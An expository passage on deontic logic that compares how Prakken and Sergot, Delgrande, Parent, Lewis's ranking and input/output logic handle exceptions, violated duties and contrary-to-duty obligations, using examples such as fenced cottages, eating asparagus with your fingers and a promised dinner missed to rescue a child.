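3. **Decide what is settled.** Beirlaen and Straßer cite three things that can settle a matter, which are the passage of time, causal necessity and practical impossibility. Ciabattoni and colleagues require only that the condition is true and could have been false. The stricter standard seems better when we are advising Jones before the last train has left. If he could settle the matter just by deciding to stay at home, he could get rid of his obligation to go by not wanting to go.
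4. **Detach the obligation, and note what kind it is.** Straßer would ask whether it is proper or instrumental, and Won whether the "ought" is a rule or a verdict. Ciabattoni and colleagues would label it with the fact it came from.

Suppose you have pulled the child out of the canal and it is now midnight. If you miss a dinner you promised to attend, you ought to apologise. The dinner is over, so it is settled that you missed it. Your host threatened only to take back his car, so the threat is not a defeater, and you ought to apologise. If it were half past eight, with the child safe and dinner still being served, it would not yet be settled that you would miss it, and you ought to change into dry clothes and go.

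## Checking the result: exceptions, violations and obligations that vanish

Suppose two people missed a dinner they had promised to attend. One was pulling a child out of a canal, and the other was at home watching a film. Each should apologise to the host, but only the second did anything wrong. A method for deriving obligations has to distinguish these cases, and logicians use a few small examples to check whether it does.

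One is a set of rules for a holiday cottage, from Prakken and Sergot (1997), in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*:

1. A cottage must not have a fence.
2. If a cottage has one anyway, the fence must be white.
3. Seaside cottages may have fences.

The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has violated nothing, because rule 3 makes an exception to rule 1. An inland owner with a white fence has complied with rule 2 but violated rule 1, and still has to pay any fine for having a fence. A violated obligation has to stay in force, because if rule 1 stopped applying once the fence was up, there would be nothing to fine her for.

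The other example is Horty's, about table manners:

1. Do not eat with your fingers.
2. Keep your napkin on your lap.
3. If your host serves asparagus, eat it with your fingers.

Like the seaside owner, a guest who eats asparagus with her fingers falls under an exception to the first rule and does not violate it.

### Why a white fence is not like asparagus

The rules about white fences and asparagus each apply in narrower circumstances than a general rule and require something that the general rule forbids. A system that checks only for these two features will treat the inland owner's white fence as an exception.

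Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, adds a third feature, which comes from earlier work by Tan and van der Torre. A specific rule overrides a general one only if:

- nobody can do what both rules require,
- the specific rule has a narrower condition, and
- its condition is compatible with what the general rule requires.

You can avoid eating with your fingers even when asparagus is served, so the asparagus rule can override the general one. Rule 2 applies only to cottages with a fence, which already violate rule 1's ban on fences. By the same test, "if you kill, do it gently" applies only when someone violates "do not kill".

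Delgrande, in *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (2020), uses only the first two conditions, so the result depends on how we write rule 2. If rule 2 requires "a white fence", it conflicts with rule 1 and overrides it, so the inland owner has violated nothing. If rule 2 requires only "white", as a separate proposition, the rules don't conflict and she has violated rule 1. Delgrande writes the rule about gentle killing in the second way and gets the right answer, but whether someone is fined shouldn't depend on how we write the rule.

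Delgrande has a neat way to write permissions such as rule 3. "If A, you may do B" becomes "if A and B, then B". Nobody can violate such a rule, but it can override another one, so the seaside owner may have a fence but doesn't have to. The same form would suit the coerced promise, because the threat frees you from having to go to dinner without obliging you to stay away.

We can't simply add this device to Parent's system. The rewritten rule 3 applies when the cottage is by the sea and has a fence, which is incompatible with having no fence. By the third condition, the seaside owner would then be violating rule 1. Parent leaves for future work the question of how to handle permissions that create exceptions.

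### Does a duty survive its own violation?

Parent and van der Torre state this check as a pattern of inference. From O(B/A), we should be able to infer O(B/A & ¬B). If you ought to obey the speed limit, you ought to obey it even if you are driving too fast.

The reverse pattern is too strong, although it has some appeal because there should be no violation without a prior obligation. Suppose that if you travel by metro, you ought to have a ticket. By the first pattern, you still ought to have one if you travel by metro without one. But "you travel by metro without a ticket" is logically equivalent to "you travel by metro or have a ticket, and you have no ticket". The reverse pattern then implies that if you travel by metro or have a ticket, you ought to have a ticket, which would impose a duty even on somebody who bought a ticket and stayed at home.

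Some systems fail the original check because they require obligations to be consistent with the facts. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) imposes this requirement to deal with a version of Chisholm's paradox about a manager who ought to review a budget. Once it is a fact that she does not review it, the rule no longer produces the obligation to do so, so we can still work out what she should do next but not what she did wrong. Prakken and Sergot make the same complaint about earlier systems in which the secondary obligation blocks the primary one.

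The reason for the requirement is that nobody can have no fence given that there is one. Prakken and Sergot answer that an obligation is relative to a context, meaning whatever someone takes as settled when deciding what to do. An owner choosing paint takes the fence as settled, and in that context the fence ought to be white. But the people who made the rules don't have to accept her context, and in the wider one, where the fence isn't taken as settled, there still ought to be no fence. A system can therefore pass the check by keeping the violated duty in the wider context, even if it rejects the pattern from Parent and van der Torre.

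Violating one duty should also leave unrelated duties in force. In another of Prakken and Sergot's examples, people have a duty not to kill and a duty not to offer anyone cigarettes. A murderer still has a duty not to offer his victim a cigarette.

### Extending a duty to a new case

If someone tells a child not to eat with her fingers, she should assume that this applies to asparagus too, unless she hears otherwise. With f for eating with your fingers and a for asparagus, we should be able to derive O(¬f/a) from O(¬f) alone. Without this inference, we would need a separate rule for every dish.

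Once we add the asparagus rule, O(f/a), we should withdraw O(¬f/a). But the napkin rule should still extend to asparagus, because eating asparagus doesn't conflict with having a napkin on your lap. We therefore need to extend each duty to specific cases by default, unless something blocks that duty.

If we extend every duty without restriction, we get both O(f/a) and O(¬f/a). Lewis's ranking of worlds extends too few. There, O(¬f) means that you don't use your fingers in the best worlds. But there may be no asparagus in any of those worlds, and then we can't infer from them how to eat it. So O(¬f/a) does not follow, but neither does the duty to use a napkin with asparagus.

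Some systems that extend duties by default let an exception to one duty cancel other duties. Under such a system, a guest who may eat asparagus with her fingers would also be free to drop her napkin on the floor. Judea Pearl noticed a similar problem in reasoning about what is normal. Penguins are exceptional birds because they don't fly, and a system may then also stop inferring that they have wings.

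### How the exception becomes forbidden

Lewis's ranking has a stranger consequence. From "do not eat with your fingers" and "if there is asparagus, eat with your fingers", it follows that there ought to be no asparagus. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is asparagus in one of the best worlds.
2. No world is better than this one, so it is also one of the best worlds with asparagus.
3. By O(f/a), you eat with your fingers in it.
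4. By O(¬f), you don't eat with your fingers in it.
5. This is a contradiction, so there is no asparagus in any of the best worlds. That is what O(¬a) means.

Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception". Horty had used it as an objection to the whole approach, because being served asparagus is not a less than ideal situation.

The same proof is harmless in the cottage example. If we replace asparagus with a fence, the proof shows that there ought to be no fence, which rule 1 already requires. The ranking works well for violations but goes wrong for exceptions because it treats them the same way.

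This failure is easy to miss in moral examples. If you ought to dine, but ought not to dine if a child is drowning, it follows that no child ought to be drowning. That conclusion sounds right, but not for the reason the derivation gives, which is that a drowning child would keep you from dining. Suppose instead that you ought to be at the hospital instead of dining if your sister has her baby tonight. It would follow that she ought not to have her baby tonight.

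One possible defence of the inference is that people should not create conflicts between their duties. In an example that Parent and van der Torre discuss, a woman has promised to go to a birthday party but doesn't want to. Before leaving home, she deliberately leaves the coffee machine on so that she will have to hurry back to prevent a disaster. She certainly does wrong, but the danger and her plan to get out of the promise can explain why. Neither explanation applies to a host who serves asparagus or to a sister who goes into labour.

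### Counting violations at four dinners

We can avoid the prohibited exception by changing how we rank the worlds. With only the rules about fingers and asparagus, we have four kinds of dinner to compare. The second column counts every broken rule. The third leaves out the general rule when the more specific one overrides it. This is Delgrande's method, although Delgrande's example uses pizza instead of asparagus.

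| Dinner | Violations by simple counting | Violations if the specific rule overrides |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, no fingers | None | None |
| No asparagus, fingers | General rule | General rule |
| Asparagus, fingers | General rule | None |
| Asparagus, no fingers | Asparagus rule | Asparagus rule |

If we simply count violations, the first dinner is the only one with none, so again there ought to be no asparagus. The two dinners with asparagus tie at one violation each, so we can't even conclude that you should eat asparagus with your fingers. Giving more weight to the specific rule would break this tie, but the first dinner would still be best.

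Delgrande's method ranks the first and third dinners as equally good. Asparagus is no longer forbidden, and if there is asparagus, you should eat it with your fingers.

However, you use your fingers at one of the two best dinners and not at the other, so we can't derive any obligation about using your fingers until we know whether there is asparagus. The general rule no longer gives us an obligation, merely because an exception is possible. Parent calls this the "drowning effect", and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check whether people are complying with a rule.

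It even affects the example Delgrande uses to introduce the approach. Given the rules about hands and pizza, and that somebody is eating out on a Thursday, the best outcome is supposed to be that she does not eat with her hands. Under the formal definitions, this follows only if we add that she is not eating pizza.

Delgrande thinks the tie is correct, because eating pizza with your hands is no worse than eating something else with a fork. His approach also aims to find the best outcome in given circumstances rather than to work out which obligations hold. Suppose you should wear sunglasses if the sun is shining. If you aren't wearing any, the best outcome is that the sun isn't shining, but it would be silly to call that an obligation. The approach is reasonable for a robot waiter that can see what is on the plate, but less helpful to a parent who wants to teach a child table manners before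 dinner.

### Ranking worlds by what is normal

Parent keeps this way of counting violations but adds a second ranking, of how normal each world is. This ranking uses rules we supply about what normally happens, such as "normally there is no asparagus". When we say that people ought not to eat with their fingers, we usually have normal circumstances in mind, so we compare only the most normal worlds of each kind.

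Write N(X) for the most normal worlds in which X holds, and u ≽ v for "u is at least as good as v", which means that every rule violated in u is also violated in v. Then:

O(B/A) ⇔ there is a v in N(A & B) such that no u in N(A & ¬B) has u ≽ v

In other words, some normal way of doing B is not matched by any normal way of failing to do it. If asparagus is unusual, the dinners give these results:

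- **You ought not to eat with your fingers.** We compare the two dinners without asparagus, and the one without fingers is better.
- **If there is asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.** We compare the two dinners with asparagus, and the one with fingers is better.
- **It does not follow that there ought to be no asparagus.** Eating asparagus with your fingers involves no violation, so no dinner without asparagus is better.
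- **If there is asparagus, you ought to use your napkin.** Every dinner without a napkin violates the napkin rule, and you can eat asparagus with your fingers and a napkin on your lap.

The two rankings have to treat exceptions differently. A bird that doesn't fly is unusual, and a penguin that flies with artificial wings is even more unusual, so violating a specific generalisation should make a world less normal than violating a general one. An ordinary penguin is also an unusual bird, even though it does what penguins normally do. With duties, however, someone who follows the specific rule does nothing wrong by departing from the general one.

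Parent's full example adds a restaurant where people normally eat asparagus. By the definition, if you are at this restaurant, you ought to eat with your fingers, even before you know what is on your plate. This default is sensible if the restaurant serves little else. If the waiter brings soup, the general rule applies again.

The system passes the main checks. Parent proves that a duty extends to any more specific case in which someone could fulfil it, as long as no rule overrides it. Violating a duty does not remove it, because whether an obligation holds depends on the rankings, not on what actually happens. The inland owner who puts up a fence still ought to have none, although the system does not yield O(no fence/fence), since no world has both a fence and no fence.

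So "you ought not to eat with your fingers" remains true even while you are eating asparagus with them. To find violations, we therefore have to use the list of violations, which leaves out overridden rules, and not just compare what people do with the general duties.

The general duty survives only if we supply the right rules about what is normal. Parent's proof that it survives assumes, among other things, a rule that each overriding circumstance is abnormal. Without any such rule, the duty not to use your fingers disappears, as it does for Delgrande. In a town where hosts normally serve asparagus, a general duty to use your fingers replaces it. Using your fingers may be good advice for visitors there, but this result makes a general duty depend on how common its exceptions are. On Väyrynen's view, by contrast, the principle against killing could remain true even if most killings were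 justified.

### The link with input/output logic

Parent also connects this approach to "input/output logic", which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning "if a, then x is obligatory". The facts are the input, and the obligations are the output. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007) explains that the basic version ignores the subtleties of contrary-to-duty norms, so the constrained version adds a test of consistency. In the form that Parent uses, it works as follows:

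1. Treat each norm as an ordinary "if … then" statement.
2. Find every largest possible set of norms that is consistent with the input.
3. For each set, derive everything that follows from the input and those norms.
4. Accept only what follows from every set.

If the input is that there is a fence, we have to drop "no fence" and keep "if there is a fence, a white fence". The output is that there ought to be a white fence. Like other systems that require obligations to be consistent with the facts, this procedure loses the violated duty to have no fence. To recover that duty, we have to run the procedure again without the fence in the input.

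To compare the two approaches, Parent adds to each rule the condition that no overriding rule applies. "Do not eat with your fingers" becomes "if there is no asparagus, do not eat with your fingers". Parent then proves that constrained input/output logic yields exactly the same obligations as a ranking of worlds by their violations, with overridden rules left out. This result uses the older definition, on which O(B/A) means that B holds in all the best A-worlds, and it covers only systems without rules about what is normal. For the new definition, still without those rules, Parent proves only that if input/output logic yields an obligation whose condition is possible, the new definition yields it too.

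The exact match therefore covers a part of the theory that still has Delgrande's problem. The rewritten rule gives "unless there is asparagus" the requirement reading, so it yields no obligation about fingers until we establish that there is no asparagus. The normality ranking solves this problem, but neither theorem covers the ranking.

### Violating the duty that made the exception

Parent and van der Torre describe another case. You should not take a child's bike that someone has left in the street. But if an elderly neighbour has collapsed and the nearest phone is a block away, you ought to take the bike and call for help. If you take the bike and go for a ride instead, you have failed to help your neighbour and have also taken a bike without any excuse.

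In their informal explanations, both Delgrande and Parent say that complying with the more specific rule prevents a violation of the general one. But their formal definitions require only that the specific rule applies, so if you take the bike for a joyride, you violate the duty to help but not the rule against taking the bike, and the joyride is no worse than standing still. We could repair this by also requiring compliance, but the link with input/output logic would then need a new proof.

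### Trying the checks on the dinner

If you promised to dine and a child is drowning, neither the rule about keeping promises nor the rule about rescue is more specific, so neither overrides the other. Parent's system implies both that you ought to dine and that you ought to save the child, and Parent leaves priorities among duties to future work. Delgrande lets us rank the rescue rule higher, which makes saving the child the best outcome. But the broken promise is still listed as a violation, just as it would be if you had stayed at home to watch a film.

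If we add the more specific rule "if you promised to dine and a child is drowning, save the child instead", the list of violations is empty, which is correct because you did nothing wrong. With Delgrande's rule for permissions, the list would also be empty if your host had threatened you and you stayed away. But you owe an apology only in the first case, so we still need to know whether the promise was outweighed or void.

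| Check | Correct result | Systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does a general duty extend to specific cases? | With no other rule, don't eat asparagus with your fingers | Lewis's ranking |
| Does an exception block the general duty? | With the asparagus rule, you may use your fingers | Systems that extend every duty without restriction |
| Do unrelated duties survive an exception? | Keep your napkin on your lap | Lewis's ranking, and systems that treat an exceptional case as exceptional in every way |
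| Is the exceptional circumstance still allowed? | Your host may serve asparagus | Lewis's ranking, and simple counting of violations |
| Does a violation differ from an exception? | An inland white fence violates the rule against fences | Systems in which any narrower conflicting rule overrides, including Delgrande's if rule 2 requires "a white fence" |
| Does a duty survive its violation? | There still ought to be no fence | Systems that require duties to fit the facts, including constrained input/output logic with the fence as input |
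| Does a duty survive a merely possible exception? | Don't eat with your fingers, even if you don't know the menu | Delgrande's system, and Parent's without a rule that asparagus is unusual |
| Does the general duty return if you violate the one that overrode it? | The joyride violates the rule against taking the bike | Delgrande's and Parent's formal definitions |
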